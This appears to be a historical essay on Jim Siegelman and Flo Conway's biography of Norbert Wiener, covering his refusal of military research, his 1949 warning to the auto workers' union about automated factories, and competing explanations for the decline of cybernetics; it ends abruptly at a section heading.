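# Jim Siegelman's biography of Norbert Wiener and Wiener's warnings on automation

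## Who is Jim Siegelman, and how did he and Flo Conway research Norbert Wiener's life?

Jim Siegelman is an American journalist who writes with Flo Conway. Their third book together, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), is a biography of the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964). Wiener founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and after the Second World War he gave much of his energy to warning people about its uses. He expected self-regulating machines to take over factory work and routine judgment. He refused to do military research, and he worried that a machine might pursue the goal its builders had set instead of the one its users had in mind. Later writers on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, could have found those warnings in the biography or in Wiener's own books. The first step in telling which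 source they used is to identify what the biographers found that earlier readers did not have.

### From cults to cybernetics

Siegelman took honours in philosophy at Harvard, where he was president of the *Lampoon*, the student humour magazine. He then studied philosophy, linguistics and semiotics on a fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge. Conway has a journalism degree from the University of New Mexico and reached doctoral candidacy in an interdisciplinary communication programme at the University of Oregon. These details come from a joint biography on the American Society for Cybernetics website. Nearly everything public about Siegelman and Conway covers them as a pair. They share bylines, appear together on programmes such as the MindShift Podcast, and are jointly credited with a 2014 keynote on Wiener. No known statement about Wiener comes from Siegelman alone, so his part of the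 work cannot be separated from hers.

Conway and Siegelman's first book, *Snapping* (1978), was about people who join a cult and seem to change personality almost at once, which they called "snapping". They also applied the term to people leaving cults and to political conversions like that of Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who took up her kidnappers' cause. They proposed that intense group indoctrination could alter the brain's pathways, causing a disorder they called "information disease". *Holy Terror* (1982) extended their work from small groups to whole populations, describing how the American religious right used satellite and cable television, computerised direct mail and local organising networks to win votes and donations.

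The idea of communication connects these subjects to Wiener. Both books explain their subjects by the messages that reach people and what those messages do to them, where a psychologist might look to personality or a sociologist to class. The biographical note on the pair at the American Society for Cybernetics describes their outlook as grounded in the communication sciences, and the Wiener book as a return to the scientific foundations of their own work. It adds that Wiener's activism had informed every aspect of their collaboration. So they came to him as admirers whose own work built on his, which probably helps to explain both the years they spent on the book and its warmth.

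Their cult research had drawn serious criticism, mostly over data gathered after *Snapping* first appeared. In *Science Digest* in 1982, they reported that former members who had spent more hours a week in ritual and indoctrination suffered more long-term ill effects. A 1986 paper with a third author, Coggins, drew on 426 former members of 48 groups. About 70% of them had gone through deprogramming, in which outsiders, often hired by the family, pressed a member to renounce the group, and 44% came from a single organisation, the Unification Church. Langone, himself a critic of cults, explained in *Research on Destructive Cults* that researchers who find their subjects through networks critical of cults will tend to meet more deprogrammed people, because people associate with others like themselves. He recruited for his own survey in a similar way, by asking subjects to suggest others, but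 among 301 people from 101 groups, only 13% had gone through deprogramming and 5% came from the Unification Church.

The social psychologist Brock Kilbourne made a second criticism in *The Conway and Siegelman claims against religious cults* (1983), where he re-analysed their figures and found no support for their conclusions. Five years later another psychologist, Lee Kirkpatrick, showed that Kilbourne had made statistical errors and that the right methods gave the opposite answer. Doubts remained about whom Conway and Siegelman had asked.

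### Wiener's life and the idea of feedback

Wiener's father, the linguist Leo Wiener, set out to produce a prodigy and succeeded. Vallée (2006), who knew Wiener in the 1950s, reviewed *Dark Hero of the Information Age* for a cybernetics journal and repeats the book's account that Wiener read at three, recited Greek and Latin at five, and started algebra, geometry and physics at nine. He entered Tufts College at eleven and had a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. One newspaper called him the most remarkable boy in the world. *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life* (Dean, 2005) describes how years of his father's criticism left him hypersensitive and prone to deep depression as an adult.

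Wiener studied in Europe with Bertrand Russell, G. H. Hardy and David Hilbert, then joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and stayed for the rest of his career. In the 1920s he worked out the mathematics of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid or gas, which made it possible to calculate how probable any given path was. He married Margaret Engemann, a German immigrant, in 1926, and they had two daughters, Barbara and Peggy.

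During the war, Wiener applied his work on random paths to anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to climb, so a gunner has to aim where the aeroplane will be when the shell gets there. Wiener treated the flight path as a series of readings that were partly regular and partly random. He used the statistics of past readings to derive the prediction with the smallest average squared error. His report on the method, which the authorities classified in 1942 and engineers nicknamed "the Yellow Peril", came out as a book in 1949.

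Pointing the gun was a separate job from prediction, and it relied on feedback, which means using information about a system's results to correct its behaviour. Suppose the prediction calls for the barrel to stand at 40 degrees and it stands at 37. A sensor converts the barrel's position into an electrical signal, a circuit subtracts that signal from the command, and the three-degree difference drives the motor. As the barrel rises, the difference shrinks and the motor eases off. If the barrel overshoots to 41, the difference changes sign and the motor pushes it back. Nobody has to calculate the friction in the bearings beforehand, because the loop corrects whatever error arises. But the loop only makes the gun follow the command, so if the prediction is wrong, the gun will aim at the wrong place.

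Mark Williams, in MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005), credits the gun's feedback loop to engineers and the equations for prediction to Wiener, which corrects the claim that Wiener invented feedback. Glanville (2023), a cybernetician who learned the story from *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, relates that Wiener's method was about ten times as accurate as a rival from the Bell company, but that the weapons used Bell's. The book's jacket credits Wiener's technical work with a "pivotal role in the Allied victory", which is hard to reconcile with Glanville's account.

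Wiener saw how widely the feedback loop applied. Someone picking up a glass watches the gap between hand and glass and closes it, much as the gun does. He set out an early form of the idea in a 1943 paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, then tried it out on biologists and social scientists at a series of Macy Foundation conferences between 1946 and 1953. *Cybernetics*, published in 1948, was highly technical, but to general surprise it made him famous. *The Human Use of Human Beings* followed in 1950 and explained the social consequences to ordinary readers. According to Glanville, Wiener thought it at least as important as *Cybernetics*.

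In 1951 Wiener suddenly broke with the McCulloch group, his colleagues in studying the brain, who included the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the mathematician Walter Pitts and the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. He later wrote two volumes of autobiography and traveled widely, including to India and the Soviet Union. He received the National Medal of Science shortly before he died in Stockholm in March 1964. His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, came out after his death and won a National Book Award.

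### Eight years of research

Conway and Siegelman say the biography was "eight years in the making and a dozen more in the planning". Counting back from 2005 would put the idea in the mid-1980s, not long after *Holy Terror*. They worked from Wiener's papers at MIT, records the family had kept, government files and interviews.

Wiener's papers are the most reliable source, because a dated letter shows what he told someone and when, and other scholars can check it. But his letters show only what he wrote down. He cut off the McCulloch group, in Dean's words, "apparently without a word of real explanation to anyone", so the archive can't supply his reason.

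The book's jacket advertises newly declassified documents from the FBI and the CIA, and the two chapters on the Cold War years were clearly new to some informed readers. Davis (2005), in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, remembers sitting in on one of Wiener's courses in 1950. He knew of several mathematicians who had suffered severe harassment in those years, but had not realised that Wiener was among them. Government files are strong evidence that agents watched someone and of what they suspected, but they don't establish whether the suspicions were true. According to the jacket, the agencies also meant to thwart Wiener's activism and the spread of cybernetics. To support that claim, one would want a memorandum that states the motive.

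The family records and the interviews cover parts of Wiener's private life that the other sources cannot, such as family dinners, the state of his marriage and his black moods. Brown (2006), reviewing the biography in *Physics Today*, singles out the material from the two daughters as new, and notes that it became public only after their estranged mother died. Lettvin, one of the scientists Wiener had dropped, also talked to Conway and Siegelman. But witnesses like these were describing events about half a century old, and some of them had been hurt by what happened. An interview can establish that a person remembers or believes something, but proving that it happened requires a second witness with no stake in it or a document from the time.

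Hope Franklin O'Neill, the daughter of Wiener's sister Constance, wrote to The New York Review of Books in September 2005 that Conway and Siegelman had never contacted her or Wiener's two other nieces, although the publisher's page for the 2006 paperback advertises "exclusive access to Wiener's closest family members, friends, and colleagues". O'Neill had spent long stretches of her childhood in the Wiener house. She also thought that the book quoted too few of his distinguished younger colleagues. Her objections resemble the old complaint about the cult survey, that the people Conway and Siegelman reached were not a fair sample of those they might have reached. These gaps do little harm to the account of what Wiener published, but they do a good deal of harm to the portrait of his wife, which O'Neill flatly disputes.

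### What the earlier biographies had left

Davis counts Conway and Siegelman's biography of Wiener as the fifth, including two that Wiener wrote himself, *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) and *I Am a Mathematician* (1956). Steve Heims and Pesi Masani wrote the other two.

Twenty-five years before Conway and Siegelman's book, Heims's double biography *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980) contrasted Wiener, who refused to work for the military, with von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to shape the modern computer and went on doing military work. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing *Dark Hero of the Information Age* in 2005, complained that Heims had turned the pair into a struggle between black and white. Heims replied, on the same letters page as O'Neill, that only one of his themes, the two men's attitudes to the nuclear arms race, could plausibly be read that way. He said the rest of the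 book was largely about their friendship and shared interests such as biology. He had also found in the archives an important 1946 letter from von Neumann that Dyson thought he had missed.

*Norbert Wiener, 1894–1964* (1990), by Masani, who had written papers with Wiener, is the biography to consult for formulas and theorems. The reference list in Stone (1983), a review of Heims, also lists Masani as an editor of Wiener's collected works and shows that his biography grew out of an encyclopedia article.

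Brown divides the books on Wiener by subject, with Heims covering his politics, Masani his science, and Conway and Siegelman his private life. Reviewers disagree about how well Conway and Siegelman's book covers the science. Vallée found its science accurate and clear. Krantz (2007), writing for an engineering society's magazine, thought that the book gave far less room to the mathematics than to Wiener's inner life, and that it made him out to be "in essence, crazy". Both can be right, since a short explanation can still be accurate. The book's new contributions are the family material, the declassified files and above all the explanation of the 1951 break, which Davis believed nobody had published before. Wiener's public warnings were not new, since he had published them himself.

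### How the book is arranged

Conway and Siegelman (2006) divide the biography into sixteen chapters in three parts, with a prologue and an epilogue. The first part, "The Elephant's Child", covers Wiener's life from his childhood as a prodigy to the birth of cybernetics. It is named after Rudyard Kipling's story about a young elephant who cannot stop asking questions. The second, "In the Court of Cybernetics", covers the Macy conferences and the success of his book *Cybernetics*, and ends with a chapter on the break called "Breach and Betrayal".

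The biography's stated aim, printed on the jacket, is to "rescue Wiener's genius from obscurity". Mathematicians still use the Wiener process and Wiener measure all the time, and several learned societies give prizes in his name. But the man himself had faded from memory, along with his opinions about what his science would do to other people's lives. Davis had assumed that readers of a newsletter for applied mathematicians would need no introduction to Wiener, until a longtime member of the society told him that younger people knew "Wiener" only as an adjective. The book covers Wiener's opinions most fully in its third part, "Aftermath", which opens with a chapter called "A Scientist Rebels".

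## What did Wiener say and do about automated factories and military research?

Conway and Siegelman took that chapter's title from Wiener's open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly* of January 1947, in which he refused to help a missile engineer. Two and a half years later, he wrote privately to the head of a trade union, offering his help against the automatic factory. Readers could find both letters long before the biography came out in 2005.

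### Refusing to help with missiles

According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led Wiener to refuse any further dealings with government or industry. His letters from the time support the claim about government. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), quotes two from October 1945. In one, Wiener told his friend Giorgio de Santillana that he had considered giving up science because he knew no way to publish "without letting my inventions go to the wrong hands". In the other, which he never sent, he wrote to MIT's president that he meant to resign and leave scientific work "completely and finally". The claim about industry is too strong, because as late as 1949 he was prepared to give his ideas to a company with a decent labour policy, if he could find one.

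In late 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. *The Atlantic*'s editor described the engineer's employer only as "a great aircraft corporation", but Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies it as Boeing. According to Davis, the paper was the "Yellow Peril", Wiener's report on predicting an aeroplane's path. Wiener refused to send it and gave the magazine his reply to the engineer.

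In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that after Hiroshima, scholars could no longer assume it was innocent to follow their custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked for it. He said the scientists who built the bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the only practical use of a guided missile was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. If he was unwilling to take part in bombing defenceless people, he reasoned, he had to take responsibility for whom he told about his work.

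The claim about missiles is the weakest step in Wiener's argument. He had developed his method for shooting down bombers, and a missile that did that might protect a city. But the principle doesn't depend on that claim, because the engineer had told Wiener why he wanted the paper, so Wiener could not say he didn't know how it would be used.

Davis points out that the refusal seems inconsistent with Wiener's belief that scientific information should be freely available. Wiener saw the difficulty. In the same letter he objected to military secrecy, arguing that scientists who could not talk even to others on the same project would end up taking no responsibility for anything. He was willing to censor himself, but would "not accept a censorship in which I do not participate".

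Wiener conceded that others would supply what one scientist withheld. Boeing could apply to the government body that owned the paper and, with enough effort, would get it. He was protesting only "pro forma", and was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue in public. The refusal had even less practical effect after 1949, when the paper came out as a book that anyone at Boeing could buy. Its publication didn't break his word, because he had promised to hold back only future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

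Wiener gave a better answer in 1954, when he wrote that, given time, there was "no distinction between arming ourselves and arming our enemies". Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* explains that much of the cost of a new weapon goes on proving that it can work, and once it exists every rival knows that it can. So a scientist who refuses to work on a weapon may be declining to do the expensive part for everyone. Refusing only helps, though, if nobody else is about to build the weapon anyway.

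James Fenwick (1947), a friendly critic, called the refusal honourable in *Pure Science*, an article for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, but asked which results a scientist ought to suppress. Nobody can predict which results will have military uses, so Wiener's rule seems to require suppressing all of them. This is a serious problem for his promise about future work, but much less of one for his refusal, because in that case he knew the intended use. Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn missiles and condone area bombing. That was unfair to Wiener, who had ruled out "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples" without any exception for ordinary bombs.

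Fenwick was more convincing about how research worked. Scientists, including Einstein, had alerted the military to the possibility of an atomic bomb, so Wiener could hardly put all the blame on generals. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. Fenwick thought that individuals no longer had the resources to do significant work alone, which made Wiener's protest a "brave but utopian gesture". Triclot similarly finds it hard to see how a single inventor's responsibility can operate if invention has become collective.

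Davis remembers that most mathematicians respected Wiener's choice and then "went off and did what they wanted to do". According to Noble, MIT came to depend on the Department of Defense for over 90% of its research support. Some of Wiener's colleagues took his social writings as a sign of approaching senility. Wiener kept to his decision, pulling out of two professional meetings with military connections and turning to the design of artificial limbs. Davis was in the front row in November 1949 when Wiener lectured the American Mathematical Society on that subject, apparently without writing any equations on the board. A heckler in the gallery asked where the mathematics was.

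Conway and Siegelman present Wiener's refusal to do military work as the start of a rebellion. Davis's summary of their two chapters on the period begins with that decision and ends with the FBI's interest in him. That emphasis seems right for a biography, because the refusal greatly affected Wiener but had no visible effect on missile development.

### The letter to Walter Reuther

Automation, the replacement of human labour by self-regulating machines, raised the same problem for Wiener again. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from *Cybernetics*, had already described the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control. General Electric approached him twice in the spring of 1949. Philip Alger, of its industrial controls department in Schenectady, wanted advice on servomechanisms, the feedback-controlled motors that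 could aim a gun or drive a machine tool, and Edward Lynch, at its plant in Lynn, wanted a lecture. Noble reports that Wiener refused both requests.

This time he thought refusing was not enough. He contacted a union researcher he knew and then an official of the typographers' union. He warned the official that machines would take over the trade within a generation, and Adamson notes that they did. Neither attempt succeeded, and Wiener later complained that union officials came "too directly from the workbench" to think far ahead about their own craft.

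On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Noble (1995) prints the whole letter in *Progress without People*. In it, Wiener described the system he would have advised the company to build, which centres on a small, cheap, fast computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments supply the computer with numerical readings, and its output turns shafts that work the machinery. Sensors then report the shafts' positions to the computer so that it can correct them.

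The automated factory uses the feedback loop of the anti-aircraft gun with a computer in the middle. The computer allows the same equipment to do a different job when it is given new instructions, which engineers at the time put on tape. Wiener expected the result to be "the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as his example.

Reuther's members already knew a cruder kind of automation. By October 1948 Ford's automation department had approved some 500 devices, at a cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20% and eliminate a thousand jobs. Noble explains that these were mostly machines for handling parts, with almost no feedback and hardly any computing. Wiener was warning about machines that would replace workers "on the level not of energy, but of judgment".

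Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years. If a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers, large-scale unemployment might come within two years. He did not want to be responsible for that, so he had refused the consulting job "unconditionally". But he told Reuther that his silence would only delay matters until somebody else sold industry the same idea.

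Wiener told the union it could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines itself, securing the profits for an organisation that worked for labour, or it could decide that the ideas ought to be suppressed completely. He would back either policy and wanted no payment. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would have to look for a company with a liberal and honest labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results. He worried about wages as well as jobs, writing that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour.

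Suppression made little sense on Wiener's own premises, since he had also told Reuther, correctly, that the ideas were "very much in the air". In November 1946 *Fortune* had published "Machines Without Men", in which two Canadians, J. J. Brown and E. W. Leaver, described a factory run by sensors, computers and servomotors. They admitted that it might cause "waves of temporary unemployment", and proposed retraining and a working week of two or three days. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, an engineer at General Electric in Schenectady, to try to automate machine tools, so the company that Wiener had turned down was pursuing automation without him. The remaining option was union ownership, but Wiener did not explain where a car workers' union would find the money or the engineers.

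Reuther replied by telegram on 17 August that he was deeply interested and wanted to talk as soon as the union finished negotiating with Ford, and he asked if Wiener could come to Detroit. Triclot reports that the two men exchanged letters for a few years and considered a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists, but never formed one. In a letter early in the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that certain businessmen and soldiers saw preparation for war as a chance to get rid of the unions for good.

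The unions did take up automation. In April 1955 the CIO, the federation that included Reuther's union, held a national conference on it in Washington. Reuther spoke, and so did Donald Campbell of MIT, who a few months earlier had written a newspaper article with Wiener about the fully mechanised factory. The main aim, according to a review on the Marxists Internet Archive, was to build pressure for a Congressional investigation. This fell far short of either course Wiener had offered, and he may have had little to do with the conference.

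### The "pleasant joke" forecast

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote that it was "perfectly clear" that automation would produce unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". Just before publication, he told a reporter that the new tools would take 10 or 20 years to come into full use, or less than five if there was a war with Russia. According to the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story, which the website Afflictor reproduces, whether a depression followed would depend on whether the nation misused the machines.

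Wiener's own sentence about unemployment contains no such condition. He thought the longer-term outcome depended on how the technology was used, and he called the new industrial revolution "a two-edged sword" in a passage quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log. But he expected industry to install the tools wherever they promised quick profits, whatever the damage, so his sentence about unemployment can fairly be read as a forecast.

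Wiener's forecast about the whole economy failed. The Korean War began in 1950 and did not bring the mass unemployment he had feared, though it was a much smaller war than the one he had in mind. The twenty years ended in 1969 or 1970 with no new depression. Ronald Bailey writes in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur.

In some industries he came much closer to being right. Texaco put its Port Arthur refinery under digital computer control in 1959, ten years after the letter to Reuther. According to Noble, the number of production workers in American refineries fell from 112,500 in 1957 to 81,900 in 1964. Some of that decline must have had other causes, since computer control had barely begun when the decline started. One study of Humble Oil's Baytown refinery found that 38% of its displaced workers became long-term unemployed. The refinery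 workers' union also lost its best weapon, because supervisors could now keep a plant running through a strike.

Time's *Automation* quotes Benjamin Fairless, then chairman of U.S. Steel, who called fears about automation "just plain silly" and pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950, even as dial phones spread. By 1995, however, Noble was listing telephone operators among the workers whom machines had displaced.

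Jonah Sinick made a more careful case in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), written for a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He put American unemployment at around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades, against 20% in the Great Depression. He thought Wiener had ignored how economies adjust, and he borrowed an example from the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers move to making buns, and the same thirty units make fifteen of each, so everybody still has a job and there is more to eat. Sinick concluded that Wiener had trusted one argument that felt strong, when he should have tried harder to find out why others did not share his worry.

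One reader objected that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and added that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick replied that there were now more students and more elderly men, and that far more women worked. Those changes probably explain much of the fall, but they don't rule out some effect from automation.

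Another reader argued that Sinick had tested a claim Wiener never made. Wiener was describing what would happen "taking the second revolution as accomplished", when machines could replace ordinary human judgment. The average person would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". So far, the reader said, machines had mostly devalued physical labor. This is a good reply to the hot dog example, which works because people are still needed to make the buns. If a machine can also make the buns for less than a person can live on, the displaced workers need a third job that machines cannot do as cheaply.

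Sinick answered that Wiener would not have gone to the unions of his own day about a distant future. The reader had found no timescale in Wiener's writings, but the letter to Reuther gives one. Sinick was right that Wiener meant the near future, though the reader was right about the kind of machine. Wiener believed that a computer of about 1949, connected to thermometers and photoelectric cells, could take over most of a factory worker's judgment. It couldn't, and the forecast failed more because of that engineering mistake than because of any mistake about economics. Conway and Siegelman were still defending the forecast in a 2014 keynote, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) printed in shortened form.

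Machines have since become much better at judgment. In *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, Keumars Afifi-Sabet accepts that earlier automation did not meaningfully raise unemployment, but thinks generative AI differs because it attempts to mimic cognitive skill. Afifi-Sabet acknowledges that unemployment has still not risen dramatically in recent years.

Any effect so far is more likely to show up in hiring. Afifi-Sabet cites analysis that AI adoption has affected the number of entry-level jobs, and research suggesting that some occupations are more at risk than others. If companies are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, this resembles what Noble called "silent firing" in the refineries, where companies stopped recruiting replacements for the people who left.

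## Why did Wiener and cybernetics fade, and how reliable is the book's explanation?

In August 1949 the head of one of America's largest unions answered Wiener's letter within four days, and by the end of that year *Cybernetics* had sold more than 22,000 copies. By 2005 younger mathematicians knew his name only as an adjective. Conway and Siegelman trace much of this decline to a quarrel in 1951. As Glanville reads them, they argue that Wiener's upbringing left him depressed and deeply suspicious of powerful people and institutions, and that his resulting behavior eventually killed cybernetics.

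### The break with the McCulloch group

McCulloch and Pitts had published a mathematical theory of the brain in 1943. They treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are firing. A cell that needs two active inputs computes "A and B", and a cell that needs only one computes "A or B". A network of such cells can work through a logical argument. Wiener's tools were feedback and the statistics of noisy signals.

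By 1951 Pitts was moving towards Wiener's kind of problem. *Warren and Walter*, a colleague's memoir, describes an experiment he had in mind to measure how richly brain cells were connected. He would cut a slab of brain tissue free of its connections while leaving its blood supply intact, stimulate one edge, record at the other, and calculate how the output depended on the input. The experiment was very hard and the calculation even harder, but the idea shows the kind of work the two sides might have done together.

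The group was then gathering at MIT, where Lettvin took up a post that year. According to Conway and Siegelman, Wiener's wife Margaret wanted to preside over a professor's salon and detested McCulloch, a hard-drinking bohemian. Reviewers describe her fears differently. Dean mentions a threat to Wiener's prominence at MIT, while Brown mentions the danger that McCulloch's company would worsen Wiener's depression. After trying and failing to stop the move, she told Wiener that one or more of the young men in the group had seduced the couple's elder daughter some years before. The biographers say she made this up, but Wiener believed her and immediately cut off everyone in the group.

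Davis says McCulloch fell into a long depression and Pitts into "total collapse". The biographers say, and Brown accepts, that the group also turned away from Wiener's ideas and that this was the "death knell" for cybernetics as a unified field.

### How good is the evidence?

Nobody seems to dispute that Wiener broke with the group suddenly. The harder questions are whether Margaret made the accusation, whether she knew it was false, and whether it caused the break.

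Lettvin told the biographers that it was a lie. He was close to the people she accused. *Jerome Y. Lettvin*, an obituary (Andrew, 2011), records that he had worked with McCulloch from very early days and was the first to get to know Pitts. He could speak for his own conduct and perhaps for his friends', but he can't have heard what Margaret said to her husband in private. The daughters' support counts for more, because the accusation concerned one of them. But they were estranged from their mother, who had died before their account became public. Freeman Dyson, who was otherwise impressed by the research, wondered whether the story was true, writing that "Margaret is now the accused and will never have a chance to answer".

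Hope Franklin O'Neill, Margaret's niece, whom the biographers never interviewed, quoted that remark with approval in her letter to The New York Review of Books. She had been a classmate of the younger daughter and visited Margaret several times in her last decade. She remembered Margaret as a hard-working immigrant who had earned her way to graduate school, and called her the most stable member of the family. She also questioned using "notoriously subjective personal interviews" as primary sources. But O'Neill admitted that she could not know everything her cousins had been through, and her letter doesn't discuss the accusation of 1951. The letter is evidence about Margaret's character and how the biographers chose their witnesses.

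Margaret may also have repeated something she wrongly believed. That would fit Lettvin's denial, the daughters' support and O'Neill's memory of a decent woman, and the story would have had the same effect on Wiener. The biographers therefore have a stronger case that the story set off the break than that she invented it to get rid of McCulloch.

Wiener had other grievances. Vallée says the quarrel involved both scientific and non-scientific matters, and that some negligence by Pitts had kept Wiener from getting credit for reaching results before Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Wiener cared a great deal about credit, so this could explain a quarrel with Pitts, but it doesn't really explain why he dropped McCulloch and Lettvin on the same day without a word. An accusation about his daughter explains why he dropped them all and why he would not discuss it. Brown found the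 argument "compelling", and he is probably right about what triggered the break. Glanville had heard dissent from colleagues who were around at the time, but he doesn't report what they thought had happened.

Later writers have tended to leave out the doubts. In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) writes only that the new biography "explains the break". In *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends a magazine article about Pitts by Amanda Gefter and states the wife's lie as fact. Neither Umpleby nor Aaronson offers another witness.

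Gefter's article also complicates the story of Pitts's collapse, because it describes another blow about eight years after the break with Wiener, when Pitts was 36. *Some developments associated with Walter Pitts* (gaddeswarup, 2015) quotes her account of experiments in which Lettvin, Pitts, McCulloch and the biologist Humberto Maturana showed frogs changing lights, photographs of their habitat and artificial flies dangled from magnets, and recorded the signals leaving the eye. They found that the eye picked out contrast, curvature and movement before the brain received anything. This discouraged Pitts, who had hoped to find the brain doing logic, and whose theory left little for the eye to do. Losing Wiener may well have hurt him more than this result did.

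The frog experiments are also hard to reconcile with the larger claim. *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* (Lettvin, 1998) credits Lettvin with the first demonstration of feature detectors in the visual system, cells that respond to a particular kind of shape or movement. So the group that Wiener had supposedly ruined did some of its best work without him.

### Did the FBI or Wiener's politics starve the field?

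The biographers add two political causes. Wiener had refused to work for the military or for big business, and the FBI suspected him of disloyalty. Davis dates the FBI's hostility from 1947 to 1954. Wiener wrote to scientists all over the world regardless of their politics, which was enough to attract attention, and he took an interest in Soviet cybernetics. Vallée, who visited him in the summer of 1954, was told that Wiener was considered "pink" rather than "red". By the end of that year, after the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, the leading hunter of supposed Communists, Wiener was no longer under suspicion.

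These were anxious years for Wiener, but there is little sign of damage to cybernetics. The fullest account of what became of the field is *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), by the historian Ronald Kline. In a review of the book, Stephan reports that in the 1950s foundations and the new National Science Foundation looked very favourably on grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. Any government effort to stop the subject from spreading was therefore failing.

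The US government later promoted cybernetics. Soviet planners hoped it would help them run a centrally planned economy, and some officials in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". Umpleby describes a lunch club whose members included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and the computer maker Univac. In 1964 the club founded the American Society for Cybernetics, and a grant from the National Science Foundation helped to start its journal. David Auerbach's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (2017), another review of Kline, credits the CIA itself with creating the society, and points out the irony, given that Wiener was a pacifist who refused military money. Whether or not the CIA and the FBI meant to thwart cybernetics, as the book's jacket claims, at least one person from the CIA was helping to spread it by the year Wiener died.

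Glanville summarises the rest of the biographers' argument by saying that Wiener had made cybernetics "insupportable", an outsider that refused to join the establishment. The problem with this argument is that others in the field did not share Wiener's scruples. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it became the leading American centre for cybernetics. The laboratory took government money until the early 1970s, when the Mansfield Amendment cut off funds for research unrelated to a military mission. According to Umpleby, Congress was trying to calm campuses in uproar over Vietnam.

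Glanville mentions the amendment as an alternative to the biographers' explanation. The amendment explains why the field had trouble recovering, but it came too late to start the decline, because by Stephan's account the hope of uniting the physical and social sciences was already fading in the late 1960s.

### A slow decline with several causes

Glanville's main complaint is that the biographers' story is "too simple and too unitary". The dates support him. Wiener broke with McCulloch in 1951, yet McCulloch went on chairing the Macy conferences until they ended in 1953, and cybernetics was most fashionable in the decade after the break. Kline titles one of his chapters on those years "The Cybernetics Craze". The break might have taken years to show its effects, but the popularity of cybernetics in the meantime would still need explaining.

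According to Auerbach, Kline argues that cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and a younger generation cared less about it. Wiener died in 1964, and McCulloch and Pitts died in 1969. According to the review of Kline in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the field's success also contributed to its decline, since words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech and no longer depended on the science they came from. Its popularity with science fiction writers and the counterculture made some scholars wary of it. Stephan adds that people had overused the term, and that many attempts to apply cybernetics in biology and sociology had failed. Engineers kept improving feedback control but mostly stopped calling it cybernetics.

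Shannon's information theory had no such difficulty. It measures how much uncertainty a message removes, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, regardless of what the toss decides. An engineer can use that measure to design a telephone line without having any opinion about minds. Wiener wanted to understand how a creature or a machine deals with its surroundings, a more interesting question but much harder to turn into equations. Auerbach thinks this is the main reason information theory outlasted cybernetics.

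There may not have been a unified field to destroy. Umpleby writes that "perhaps it never came together" and finds four traditions among the founders. The work of Alan Turing and John von Neumann became computer science, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. McCulloch's led to second-order cybernetics, the study of how observers understand the systems they belong to. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took the ideas into the social sciences. Cyberneticians stayed in their home departments, never agreed on fundamentals, and built few university programmes, most of which closed when their founders retired or died. Mead, who attended the Macy conferences, said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented". Glanville blames the cyberneticians' own carelessness, which he compares to leaving a box of tools on a building site and being surprised to find it empty.

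If Wiener had never heard the accusation, he and McCulloch might have kept two of Umpleby's four traditions together and trained students who believed in both. That would have been valuable, particularly for the study of the brain. But it would not have given the social scientists better results, stopped universities from organising themselves by discipline, or deterred the people who were already planning to study intelligent machines under another name.

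### Why "artificial intelligence" got its own name

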